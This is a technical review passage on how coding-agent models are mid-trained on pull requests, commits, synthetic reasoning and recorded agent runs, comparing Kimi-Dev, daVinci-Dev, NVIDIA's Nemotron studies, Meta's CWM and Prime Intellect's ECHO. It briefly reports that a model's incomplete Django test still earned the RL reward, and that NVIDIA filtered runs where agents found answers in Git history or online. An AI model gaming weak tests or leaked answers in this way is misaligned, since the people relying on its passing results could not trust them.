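In the diff patches, a loss mask covers the prompt, so the model is trained only on the answer. When a pull request links to an issue, the answer begins with the discussion under that issue, so the model is trained to write some of the developers' reasoning before the edit. The commit packs use commit messages for the same purpose, as a substitute for the reasoning behind each change.

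For the synthetic reasoning, the team had a model propose which files to change and kept only the answers that exactly matched the files in the real diff. This search is easy to check because every merged pull request records which files changed.

The synthetic interactions come closest to a real trajectory. A model explored each repository with tools that could display files and search for words but couldn't run code, because many repositories had no working environment. The team kept a run if the model had picked at least one correct file. They then had the simulated agent open the wrong files it had picked, and inserted thoughts such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". Finally, they added the human developer's commits, rewritten as tool calls.

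For last(), the agent in such a trajectory might open report.py, dismiss it, and then repair lists.py. This puts back a false start, but the data builders wrote the dismissal already knowing from the diff which file needed the fix. A model could learn from such examples to dismiss some files after opening them, without learning what to look for before doing so. The trajectories also contain no test results. Only the system prompt (the standing instructions to the agent) is excluded from the loss, so the model learns to predict what the tools return as well as what the agent does. Yang's team chose this to teach the model how the environment behaves.

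### Kimi-Dev's later stages

The model then went through a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), called a cold start, on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The model learned from these examples to analyse the problem, sketch a method and reconsider it.

By this point the model was already good at finding files, so the team used RL only for editing. The model makes ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. An attempt at a patch earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of the real tests and 0 otherwise. An attempt at a test earns 1 if the test fails on the old code and passes once the real fix is in place. Training then compares each reward with the average for the same problem:

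advantage of attempt i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_10) / 10

If three of the ten patches pass, those three each score 0.7 and become more likely, while the other seven each score −0.3 and become less likely. If all ten fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The team therefore set aside problems that the model had failed on all 16 attempts, and brought them back as it improved. Near the end, they also added recent successful attempts to each batch to reinforce them.

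A model can earn the reward for writing tests even when its test is incomplete. In one problem from Django, a web framework, a proper test would have checked two places in the code, but the model's test checked only one and still earned the reward. A patch that fixed only half of the bug could pass such a test.

RL brings test results into training, but only as a score. The model writes each patch in one go, and never reads an error message and tries again. When the team evaluated the model with Agentless, they used tests in a similar way. The model wrote 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue, and the team discarded any test that didn't fail on the original code. They then gave patch i the score

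S_i = Σ_j FP(i, j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i, j) / Σ_j P(j)

F(j) is the number of checks in test file j that fail before the patch, and FP(i, j) is the number of those that pass after it. P(j) is the number that pass before the patch, and PP(i, j) is the number of those that still pass after it. The first fraction measures how much of the bug the patch fixes, and the second measures how much working behavior it preserves. Submitting the patch with the highest score raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0%, with one patch and one test, to 60.4%. Even three patches and three tests did better than submitting the most common of 40 patches.

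### How much fine-tuning the training saved

To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,016 public trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model choose each step. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 48.6%, about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fairest comparison is with the 48.0% above, since the 60.4% result needed 40 patches.

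They also fine-tuned the base model, and its versions after mid-training, the cold start and RL, on different numbers of trajectories. The base model reached its best score with all 5,016 trajectories, or about 400 million tokens. The version after RL matched that score with roughly 100 trajectories, or about 8 million tokens, 48 times fewer. With almost no fine-tuning, the mid-trained version did worse than the two later ones, but it caught up after about 200 trajectories, which suggests that mid-training supplied much of the benefit. The extra training reduced the need for demonstrations, which are expensive to collect, but it used 150 billion tokens.

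Another measurement shows that the training mostly improved the agent's first attempts. The team used a language model to label the stages of each agent run and mark the point at which the agent had written its first fix but not yet tested it. Over three runs of the benchmark's 500 problems, the agent built on the base model had a correct fix at that point in 484 cases, and the agent built on the final model in 605. Further testing and revision added 94 successes for the first agent and 113 for the second. Of the 140 extra successes from the full training, 121 therefore came from better first attempts and 19 from better revision. This is about what one would expect, since the training data contained many finished edits and almost no test output.

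A bug in SymPy, an algebra library, shows what revision requires. The library's Symbol class had acquired an attribute that it wasn't supposed to have. In 40 attempts with Agentless, Kimi-Dev never found the right file. When the team ran the four models as agents, the first fix always failed, but each agent had written a short script to reproduce the bug, and rerunning it showed that the attribute was still there. Only the agent built on the final model then listed all of Symbol's parent classes and checked each one. It found that a class named Printable lacked a declaration and added the missing line. A commit of that fix would include the one new line but not the check that led to it.

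When there were few demonstration trajectories, the trained versions also did better than the base model on two other benchmarks, one with newer issues and one with nine programming languages. The gap narrowed as the number of trajectories grew.

### daVinci-Dev: the whole pull request in one example

*daVinci-Dev* objects to teaching finding and editing as separate skills. An agent editing a file has the results of its own search in view, whereas a Kimi-Dev editing example starts with the right files already supplied. By the chain rule, separate examples for finding and editing can still cover both halves of the task, but they lose the connection between the two. *daVinci-Dev* therefore puts the issue, the files and the successive edits into a single document.

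A script builds each document by downloading a pull request from GitHub, along with any linked issue and all its commits. GitHub's record of the starting point can be wrong, so the script takes the old code from the parent of the first commit. The team discards pull requests that were never merged or were made by bots. For the Python part of the data, it also discards any that don't change between one and five Python files, or that change anything else besides documentation. About six million of 13 million pull requests pass these filters.

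The script then compares the code before the first commit with the code after the last one, and treats every changed file as one the developer must have found and read. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, summarizes the pull request in one to four sentences and rewrites the commit messages to be more descriptive. Finally, the script arranges everything in a fixed order and drops documents longer than 32,000 tokens.

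| Part of the document, in order | Who supplies it | Written with knowledge of the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Issue, if there is one | A user or developer | Usually not |
| Title and description of the pull request | The developer | Yes |
| Names of the relevant files | The script, from the diff | Yes |
| Contents of those files | The old version of the project | No |
| Summary | Qwen3-235B | Yes |
| Commit messages, each followed by its edits | Qwen3-235B for the messages, the developer for the edits | Yes |

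The Python documents show edits as search-and-replace blocks, a format many agents use. They contain 41.9 billion tokens from six million pull requests in about 740,000 repositories. A second set contains 26.7 billion tokens from the 10,000 most-starred repositories across all languages. Its documents keep the ordinary diff format and include comments and reviews, so they preserve some of the discussion that led to a change.

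Much of the reconstructed reasoning was written by a person or model that already had the answer. One document concerns Waitress, a Python web server that wrongly stripped certain characters from the values in a web request. The fix deletes one line. Before the model predicts that edit, it sees a description that mentions the stripping and a summary that names the call to remove.

As with AgentPack's detailed messages, the edit becomes easy to predict, but here the difficulty moves to an earlier part of the document. If z stands for the summary, s for the old files and q for everything before them, then

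log p(z, d | q, s) = log p(z | q, s) + log p(d | z, q, s)

The second term is now easy. The first requires the model to diagnose the problem from what it has read so far. The team applies no loss mask in mid-training, so the model trains on that term too. In the AgentPack experiment, the mask covered the message, so the model got no practice at diagnosis. The developer's description still reveals part of the diagnosis before the summary begins, but the model also has to predict that description from the issue alone.

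The documents don't recover the false starts. They list only the files that the developer changed, so they omit any that were read but not changed. In the last() example, report.py would be missing. Kimi-Dev's inserted detours at least expose a model to irrelevant files. Neither method can recover the tests' output.

### Inventing the process behind finished code

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, went further and used no commits. They gave a language model a finished repository and had it generate a record of the work that might have produced it. In this record, a main agent states the requirements, plans the order of the files, and hands each file to a sub-agent, which reads related files and writes its own. To keep the record close to the facts, the researchers replaced the invented result of every read with the real file, and the output of every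 write with the real code.

They then improved the invented thoughts by search. For a real file x, they looked for the thought

z* = argmax_z log p(x | z)

that makes the code most predictable. In each of three rounds, a model proposed two alternatives to each step of the reasoning, and the researchers kept a new version only if it made the real code more probable. This objective has an obvious weakness, because the thought that best predicts a piece of code is one that already contains most of it. A programmer's actual thoughts before writing the code would usually score much worse.

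The experiment has a control that Kimi-Dev and daVinci-Dev lack. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 20 billion tokens and varied only 12% of the mixture. They filled that share with raw code from about 300,000 repositories, invented trajectories from the same repositories, or the trajectories after the search. They masked the observations out of the loss. On APTBench, which tests skills such as planning a fix and choosing a tool, the three models scored 29.02, 30.10 and 29.65, in that order. On HumanEval, they scored 34.76%, 36.59% and 37.20%, a gap of four problems out of 164 between the first and last. The results lean towards the trajectories, but the differences are small and come from one small model.

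The invented developers also write every file correctly the first time, because the researchers substitute the real code. The method can restore planning, but it produces no failed tests for the developers to respond to.

### Recording real agents

To get genuine test output, *daVinci-Dev* ran an agent on tasks built from real pull requests, each with a working copy of the project and its tests. GLM-4.6, an open model from another developer, attempted each task up to four times in SWE-agent. Discarding runs longer than 128,000 tokens left about 18,500 that passed the tests and 55,500 that failed, for a total of 3.1 billion tokens.

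They kept the failed runs because these show an agent reading errors and trying to recover. They repeated the passing runs three times in mid-training, which raised the total to about 4.5 billion tokens. The pull requests bring the full mixture to 73.1 billion. These runs record how GLM-4.6 works, so the human developers' own searches and mistakes remain lost.

The team then mid-trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on different parts of the data and fine-tuned most of them as agents. "Weak" SFT used the same public Claude trajectories as Kimi-Dev, and "strong" SFT used the 18,500 passing runs. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified solved in one attempt, averaged over four runs:

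| Mid-training data | SFT | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| All pull requests | Weak | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| None | Strong | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Strong | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| All pull requests | Strong | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Python pull requests and agent runs | Strong | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests and agent runs | Strong | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Agent runs | None | 43.7 | 47.1 |
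| Python pull requests and agent runs | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |

The pull requests added 8.4 points to the 72B model's score with weak SFT and 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, with strong SFT. Better SFT demonstrations alone added 18.6 points, more than 68.6 billion tokens of pull requests did in either case. Adding agent runs to the full set of pull requests raised the 32B model's score by another 2.0 points and the 72B model's by 0.3, a gain too small to interpret.

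The same pattern holds for Kimi-Dev. With weak SFT, mid-training on the *daVinci-Dev* pull requests roughly matched Kimi-Dev's mid-training (46.4% against about 46.0%, a figure the team read off a chart) with less than half the tokens. With strong SFT, the released Kimi-Dev model reached 56.2%, slightly below the 56.6% of the base model with no mid-training. The released model had also been through RL for Agentless, which may have made it less adaptable, and the version from before RL isn't public. Still, Kimi-Dev's large reduction in the number of demonstrations needed was shown with only one set of trajectories, and its advantage disappeared when the demonstrations were better and more plentiful.

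### What the ablations leave open

Training on Python pull requests alone gave no gain after strong SFT (56.5% against 56.6%), which is the most awkward result for the method. The 32B model showed no gain either. The team had chosen the Python data to resemble the benchmark, which is entirely in Python, but scores improved only when they first trained on pull requests in all languages. The wider set might help because of its variety, its reviews and comments, or its extra 26.7 billion tokens. The team didn't train a model on the wider set alone, so the results can't separate these explanations.

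Python pull requests look much more useful when the model gets no SFT. Adding them to the agent runs raised the 72B model from 47.1% to 54.8%. The team concludes that a model learns how to interact with the environment from the runs and gets the knowledge it needs to fix things from the pull requests. That may be right, but 54.8% is still below what the base model achieves with strong SFT and no pull requests. The team also doesn't report results for a model mid-trained on only agent runs and then given strong SFT, so we can't tell how much of the 7.7-point gain would remain after fine-tuning.

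The team also uses the successful runs in both mid-training and SFT. Strong SFT makes five passes over them, and a model that had them in mid-training has already seen each one three times. When the team added agent runs to the Python data, the score rose from 56.5% to 57.8%, but the higher-scoring model had made eight passes over the successful runs instead of five, and had also trained on 55,500 failed runs. The team takes the rise as a sign that mid-training lets a model absorb how the environment behaves more deeply than SFT alone. A few more rounds of SFT might have raised the score as much, but the team reports no such test.

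The 72B model's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, reaching 54.9% without levelling off. If the trend continued, each further gain of the same size would require multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. But the training data mixed Python pull requests with agent runs, so we can't tell from the curve which was responsible for the gains. The team also reports better scores on general coding and science questions.

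Neither the Kimi-Dev nor the *daVinci-Dev* team compared its data with the same amount of finished code. Their baselines had no mid-training, so part of any gain may come from training on billions more tokens of GitHub projects, whatever the format. Both teams also relied mainly on the same benchmark, for which the *daVinci-Dev* team repaired a few faulty tests. They built their 72B models on Qwen2.5, which may respond to this kind of data more or less than other models do. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) used one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models instead, and mid-training without agent runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by less than a point.

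## How much do code changes add once models also train on recorded agent runs?

Developers of large open models now often use both code changes and agent runs in mid-training. In *GLM-5* (2026), a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University joined a project's source files, commit diffs, issues and pull requests into single documents. These documents cover about 10 million pairs of an issue and a pull request, or 160 billion tokens. Mid-training used 1.55 trillion tokens in all, so the documents made up about a tenth of the total if the model saw each pull request once. The team increased the share of synthetic agent trajectories in the later stages of mid-training.

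Alibaba's Qwen team followed a similar plan for a coding model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team's pull-request documents contain the old code plus other files from the same project, so the model has to work out which files matter. The team also had a larger Qwen model attempt synthetic tasks in six harnesses and kept only the successful runs. It used as little synthetic data as it could because it believes too much makes a model narrow and harder to adapt later. More training on runs from one harness kept raising scores in that harness but helped much less in others.

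Singhal and colleagues point out that reports like these describe mid-training in outline and rarely measure what each ingredient contributes. Their October 2026 paper on NVIDIA's Nemotron models lists the full mixture and tests parts of it.

### NVIDIA's mixture

| Source | Share of tokens | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | A project's file tree and some of its code, the issue or description, then the change |
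| Repositories | 20.0% | Finished projects, with files that import each other placed close together |
| Replay | 20.0% | A sample of the data from the end of pretraining, to limit forgetting |
| Agent traces | 10.0% | Trajectories from more than ten harnesses |
| Long-context data | 5.0% | Other long documents |
| Diff data | 3.0% | Edits to several linked files, and the histories of single files |
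| Build and system logs | 1.2% | Output from automated builds, servers and supercomputers |

Code changes therefore make up nearly 44% of the mixture. The pull requests come from 12.1 million merges in repositories with at least ten stars. When a pull request links to an issue, a language model checks the patch against the issue for seven kinds of mismatch, such as a partial fix or a pull request that does much more than the issue asks. The team discards some mismatched pairs and repairs others, for instance by separating out unrelated changes, which addresses the problem of tangled commits. The team drops any pull request that has no linked issue and changes three lines or fewer, so it would keep the two-line repair of last() only if the developer had linked the user's complaint.

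The traces come from over a million agent runs. The team saves its best runs for SFT and uses the rest here, including runs by older models. It removes runs in which the agent found the answer in the project's Git history or on the internet. It also limits traces to 10–15% of the mixture, since other researchers have found that very long training on SFT-like data can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

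The team compares two versions of a model by giving both the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then testing them as agents. The short SFT uses 33 billion tokens and the full SFT uses 100 billion, mostly from runs by a later GLM model. Scores on the SWE-bench family are averages over three attempts per problem in OpenHands.

### Removing the agent traces

The first experiment used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The team mid-trained it for 100 billion tokens on the full mixture, and separately for 100 billion tokens on the mixture without traces, which it calls natural data. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 issues in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks to carry out at a command line. The scores are percentages solved in one attempt:

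| SFT | Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Short | Natural data | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| Short | Natural data and traces | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| Full | None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Full | Natural data | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Full | Natural data and traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

After full SFT, natural data alone raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, which is too small to count as a gain. When the team retested the fine-tuned base model for a later experiment, it scored 61.2%, above the 60.5% of the model with natural data. On Terminal-Bench, the model with natural data did worse than the base model at both lengths of SFT.

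Adding the traces raised scores by 0.3 to 8.4 points over natural data alone in all six comparisons, though the traces supplied only about 10 billion of the 100 billion tokens. In the retest, the fully mid-trained model led the base by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified instead of 3.8, which makes the overall gain from mid-training look smaller. But six results in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, so the traces seem to account for most of the gain.

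The pull requests may still help. The natural data also includes finished repositories, logs and replayed pretraining text, so its 0.8 points don't measure the effect of code changes alone. More importantly, the team didn't train a model on traces without pull requests, so we don't know whether the traces would have helped as much if the model hadn't also read millions of code changes. The team keeps natural data as the bulk of the mixture partly because it improved results in four of the six harnesses they tried.

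### More tokens and a larger model

The team then trained Lightning on the full mixture for 500 billion tokens, starting from a version that could already handle very long documents. After full SFT, its score on SWE-bench Verified was 60.7% with no mid-training, 64.1% after 100 billion tokens and 64.5% after 500 billion, so most of the gain came in the first fifth of the run. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score kept rising, from 55.8% to 57.4% at 100 billion tokens and 62.8% at 500 billion. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks, it rose from 32.0% to a peak of 36.3% at 300 billion tokens and ended at 35.5%.

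The second experiment suggests that the earlier gains from mid-training did not come mainly from getting Lightning used to long documents. The version in the first experiment had only seen documents of up to 8,000 tokens, but the starting model in the second could already handle longer ones, and it gained about as much.

Mid-training on 500 billion tokens also cut the share of SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed because the agent filled its 256,000-token context window, from 4.1% to 0.6%. The score rose by about as many percentage points, but the attempts that no longer filled the window aren't necessarily the ones that succeeded.

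Results were mixed on the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. DeepSWE, the hardest benchmark here, consists of long tasks written from scratch.

| SFT | Mid-training tokens | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | None | 71.3 | 65.9 | 52.1 | 6.4 |
| Short | 65 billion | 71.9 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 10.4 |
| Short | 280 billion | 72.1 | 67.4 | 52.2 | 12.4 |
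| Full | None | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 |
| Full | 65 billion | 72.5 | 68.2 | 52.4 | 13.5 |
| Full | 280 billion | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 |

Singhal and colleagues present the rise on DeepSWE as the clearest gain and do not treat the fall on SWE-bench Pro as a consistent effect. They estimate that scores for this model vary from run to run by about 1 point on SWE-bench Pro and 2 points on DeepSWE. After full SFT, SWE-bench Pro fell by 2.1 points and DeepSWE rose by 4.0, so each moved by about twice the usual variation. But the DeepSWE result is easier to trust because the score rose with every increase in mid-training, after both short and full SFT, while the fall on SWE-bench Pro appears only after full SFT.

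Leaked answers are also less likely to explain the DeepSWE result, since its tasks were written from scratch and the model couldn't have read a pull request that solved them. However, the team didn't repeat either of these larger experiments without the traces, so we can't tell whether code changes contributed to the gain on DeepSWE or to the prolonged improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### What LoCoDiff measures

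Training on diffs made a very large difference on one test, LoCoDiff, in which a model gets the full Git history of a file and must write out the file's current contents. For lists.py, the history might contain a commit that created the file, one that added last() and one that fixed it. An answer counts as an exact match only if every byte is correct.

The team trained two versions of Lightning for 10 billion tokens each. The version trained without diff data got 1.3% of the 198 files exactly right, compared with 29.8% for the version whose mixture was half diff data. In the 500-billion-token run, where diff data was only 3% of the mixture, the score rose from 0.0% to 26.8%.

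The jump is this large because part of the diff data has almost the same form as the LoCoDiff test. The data includes about 378,000 file histories, each with the file's first version, the commits that changed it and its final version. The team removed LoCoDiff's own repositories from the data, so the model wasn't trained on the test's answers.

This task is also very different from fixing a bug. If s_0 is the first version of a file and d_1 to d_n are the recorded diffs, each later version follows mechanically:

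s_k = apply(d_k, s_{k−1})

On LoCoDiff, the model has to keep track of the edits, sometimes dozens, but it never has to decide what to change. An agent has to choose the next diff, which the earlier text doesn't determine. An agent can also reopen a file whenever it loses track of the contents. Singhal and colleagues report no agent scores for the two 10-billion-token models, so we don't know whether the one that did much better on LoCoDiff was also better at fixing bugs.

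They had hoped that measurements like this would let them judge a base model before any SFT. They also tried a test of code completion across files, and two measurements of bits per byte. For a text of B bytes, this is

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ_t log₂ p(x_t | x_before_t)

and a lower number means that the model predicted the text better. They applied it to unseen repositories and to the most important turns in recorded agent runs on DeepSWE. The second version is the action-prediction loss itself, measured on runs the model hadn't trained on. It fell from 0.171 to 0.144 after 100 billion tokens and 0.140 after 500 billion.

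All four measurements improved with mid-training, but none tracked the results after SFT closely enough to guide the choice of data. The measurement based on agent turns came closest. The team went back to running a short SFT each time, which takes far more compute but tests the model as an agent.

### Comparison with *daVinci-Dev*

*daVinci-Dev* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about data. It names the scale and diversity of its pull requests as the dominant factors in its models' performance. Both studies have results on SWE-bench Verified for the same three stages, with strong or full SFT in every case:

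| Model | No mid-training | Code changes | Code changes and agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev*, 32B | 53.0 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, 72B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| Singhal and colleagues, Lightning | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |

For Lightning, the middle column covers all of the natural data. Code changes added similar amounts across the studies (1.1, 1.6 and 0.8 points). Agent runs added more than code changes to the two smaller models. On the 72B model, code changes added 1.6 points and agent runs only 0.3, but a difference of that size could easily be noise.

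The teams disagree partly because they emphasise different comparisons. *daVinci-Dev*'s strongest evidence for pull requests is that they added 7.7 points to a model that had trained on agent runs but had no SFT. Singhal's team tested agents only after SFT, so it has no equivalent figure. Neither study tests a model mid-trained on agent runs alone and then given the stronger SFT, so neither can show how much pull requests add once a model has trained on agent runs.

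The agent runs were also very different. *daVinci-Dev* used about 4.5 billion tokens of them, counting repeats, all from one model in one harness, and reused the successful runs in SFT. In the comparable experiment, NVIDIA used about 10 billion tokens from many harnesses, separate from its SFT data. Agent runs add more when SFT does not repeat them, which may be why they mattered more for Lightning than for the 72B model.

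NVIDIA's natural data may have added so little because so much SFT followed it. The strong SFT in *daVinci-Dev* covers 3.5 billion tokens (five passes over 0.7 billion), and NVIDIA's full SFT is almost 30 times longer. In *daVinci-Dev*, the benefit of pull requests to the 72B model shrank from 8.4 points to 1.6 as the SFT improved, so even less should remain after NVIDIA's. But NVIDIA's results don't show the benefit shrinking between its short and full SFT. With natural data, Lightning scored 1.0 point below the base model after short SFT and 0.8 above it after full SFT. The benefit may already have disappeared by the end of short SFT, which is more than nine times as long as the strong SFT in *daVinci-Dev*.

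The base models probably matter too. Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose model with a lot to learn about code. Mid-training on Python pull requests and agent runs raised the 32B version's score on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, from 58% to 81%. By contrast, Nemotron Super's average on two tests of this kind fell from 80.8% to 79.6% after 65 billion tokens. A model that already writes simple code well has less to gain from training on more of it. But the two teams also used different data mixtures, and neither tried its data on the other's base model.

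Model-written text is a less convincing explanation. *daVinci-Dev* might have benefited partly from copying the stronger model that wrote its summaries, whereas NVIDIA used a language model mainly to check and sort its pull requests. But the Python documents, which contain those summaries, gave no gain on their own after strong SFT. The gain came with the pull requests in all languages, and the team's example of that format contains the developer's own commit message and no visible summary. The team reports no test with the summaries removed.

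Neither study shows that mid-training is the best use of the tokens. Singhal and colleagues say they did not compare it with longer pretraining or more SFT, because they see it as an addition to those stages. The gap is serious because mid-training in their first experiment used 100 billion tokens, as many as full SFT. They do say that full SFT was close to saturation, and tripling its length had raised the base model's score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.6 points, so repeating more of the same SFT might not have helped much. A check that takes less compute would be to give the base model the 10 billion tokens of traces as extra SFT. If it then scored about 63%, that would show that the other 90 billion tokens weren't necessary to reach that result.

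### Should the model also predict observations?

Developers who mid-train a model on trajectories can either mask the observations out of the loss or train on them along with the actions. A model that can predict observations can predict some of the effects of its actions, which ought to help it plan.

Singhal and colleagues tested this by mid-training Lightning for 100 billion tokens with and without the mask, then applying the same SFT. The model solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt when tool responses were masked, compared with 27.5% when they weren't. Both scores are far below the team's other results because this experiment used an earlier SFT recipe. Still, the 10.3-point gap is much larger than the 3.8 points that 100 billion tokens of mid-training added in the main experiment, which used the same harness. It is also surprisingly large given that the mask covers only part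 of the traces, which are a small part of the mixture.

The team suggests that tool responses are long and noisy, and that learning to predict them may take capacity away from learning what to do. It trained each version only once, and cautiously describes the method as one that did not work "out of the box". The masked model still learns to predict some environment output, because the training mixture includes build and system logs.

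*daVinci-Dev* applied no loss mask in mid-training and still reached 58.5%. Kimi-Dev's simulated trajectories also train the model to predict tool outputs. Neither team reports a masked version for comparison, so these results show only that training on tool outputs needn't ruin a model.

Meta's Code World Model makes such predictions a central aim. As *CWM* (2025) explains, this model with 32 billion parameters trained on two kinds of record. One follows a Python program as it runs and stores the values of its variables before and after each line. For the broken version of last(), a record might look like this (the labels are invented):

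```
VARIABLES:  items = [3, 4, 5]
LINE RUN:   return items[len(items)]
RESULT:     IndexError
```

The commit that fixed last() shows the old and new lines but not the crash. Meta's team collected execution records for more than 120 million Python functions, as well as records from programming contests and the tests of real projects.

The other kind of record comes from 3 million agent runs in over 3,000 repositories. In about 55% of the runs, the agent worked on real issues, and in the rest it worked on bugs the team had introduced by deleting or altering code. The team kept failed runs because they show how the environment reacts just as well as successful ones do. The model trained on both the agent's turns and the environment's, but the team left a random half of the observations out of the loss because they varied so little.

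Together with some related datasets, these records made up 30% of a mid-training stage of 5 trillion tokens. The finished model solved 65.8% of SWE-bench Verified when it could generate several patches and choose one. But that score comes after SFT and a large amount of RL, so it is weak evidence of how much the observations contributed. Mid-training also didn't make the model a working agent in the team's RL format. Until the team added runs in that format to SFT, formatting errors kept the model from solving more than a few issues. Three rounds of such runs, each from an improved model, raised its score before the final RL stage to 30%, then 37%, then 43%.

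Prime Intellect's *True Agents Model the World* (2026) reports on predicting observations during RL instead. In ordinary RL, the loss covers only the tokens the model wrote. The company's researchers used a method called ECHO, which adds the tool outputs with a small fixed weight α. Leaving out some technical corrections, the loss is

L = −(1/N_a) Σ_actions A_t log p_t − (α/N_o) Σ_outputs log p_t

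Here p_t is the probability the model gives token t, A_t is the advantage of the attempt that contains it, and N_a and N_o are the numbers of action and output tokens. The second term is ordinary supervised training on what the tools returned. It adds almost no compute, because the model already has to process those tokens.

The main test used Forth, a programming language that is rare in models' training data. The agent could submit code, run it on inputs it chose and search the manual, but it had no access to the tests that determined its reward. To do well, it had to work out how its program would behave.

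For GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, the result depended heavily on α. With α at 0.05, its performance on unseen Forth problems began to collapse after about 50 training steps. With α at 0.005, it did better than the model trained with ordinary RL on most of the evaluations over roughly 500 steps and used fewer turns per problem, but its performance then dropped suddenly. By then it had gone through the same 419 problems nearly ten times, so the researchers suspect overfitting, though they can't rule out a random failure.

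A much smaller Qwen model with 4 billion parameters tolerated far higher values of α. It trained on the six easier levels of Forth problems, and predicting the outputs improved its results on a harder level. On a separate set of tool-use tasks, the model trained to predict outputs usually did worse than the one trained with ordinary RL. In a web-search environment, predicting the results helped at first, but scores on unseen questions fell sharply after about one pass through the data. Prime Intellect concludes that the method suits outputs that follow rules, such as those of a running program, better than outputs a model can memorise.

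These results don't directly contradict NVIDIA's. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the observations are responses to the model's own actions, and the reward keeps training the model to solve the task. In NVIDIA's mid-training, the observations were responses to other agents' actions, many were long file dumps, and they had the same weight in the loss as the actions. Meta's choice to drop half of the observations is somewhere in between. Nobody has yet varied only the weight on observations in mid-training, so the 10-point drop could come from the observations themselves or from giving them too much weight.

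Masks can also cover actions. *GLM-5* kept agents' mistakes in its SFT trajectories but excluded them from the loss, so that the model would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. *daVinci-Dev* did not mask mistakes in its mid-training data, and three quarters of the agent runs in that data had failed the tests.

In a few short early runs, Prime Intellect removed the reward and trained only on tool outputs. The model got better at predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia but clearly worse at its tasks.

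## Why can a model that predicts actions well still act badly?

During training, a model predicts each action from a history that somebody else produced. In a *daVinci-Dev* document with two commits, for example, the second edit always follows the developer's first edit. When the model works as an agent, its second edit follows its own first edit, which may be wrong. Its accuracy on recorded histories therefore doesn't measure how well it will do on histories it creates itself.

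### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of the other steps. Its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61%. That chance is 37% for 100 steps and 13% for 200. If a single mistake ruins the task, the agent fails 39% of 50-step tasks, even though it makes only half a mistake per 50 steps on average.

Mistakes are rarely independent. An agent that has just broken a file in an unusual way is in a situation that the recorded developers seldom faced, so it has had little practice at choosing what to do next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

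J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of making at least one mistake during the run, which is at most Tε. The other arises because the learner may get everything wrong after its first mistake, which adds up to at most T bad steps. In the example above, the bound is 0.5 × 50 = 25 bad steps out of 50.

That is a worst case, but some tasks behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous output. At an error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 9 mistakes in 50 items and 29 in 100, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of mistakes.

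Language models can also make more mistakes simply because they can see their earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning. In its experiments, models worked through a long series of easy steps, each time looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this only works when the model doesn't need the older ones. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises these experiments, larger models were just as susceptible, but the effect disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering.

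The 61% figure is therefore too optimistic for an agent whose mistakes lead to more mistakes, and too pessimistic for one that notices a failing test and undoes its last edit.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that trains a model on the situations its own actions lead to. It first trains a model on the expert's demonstrations. It then runs the model, records the situations that arise, and has the expert say what to do in each one. It adds these answers to the original data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the process. For a coding agent, this would mean letting the model break report.py and then asking a programmer for the next step.

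If ε now stands for the error rate in the learner's own situations, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

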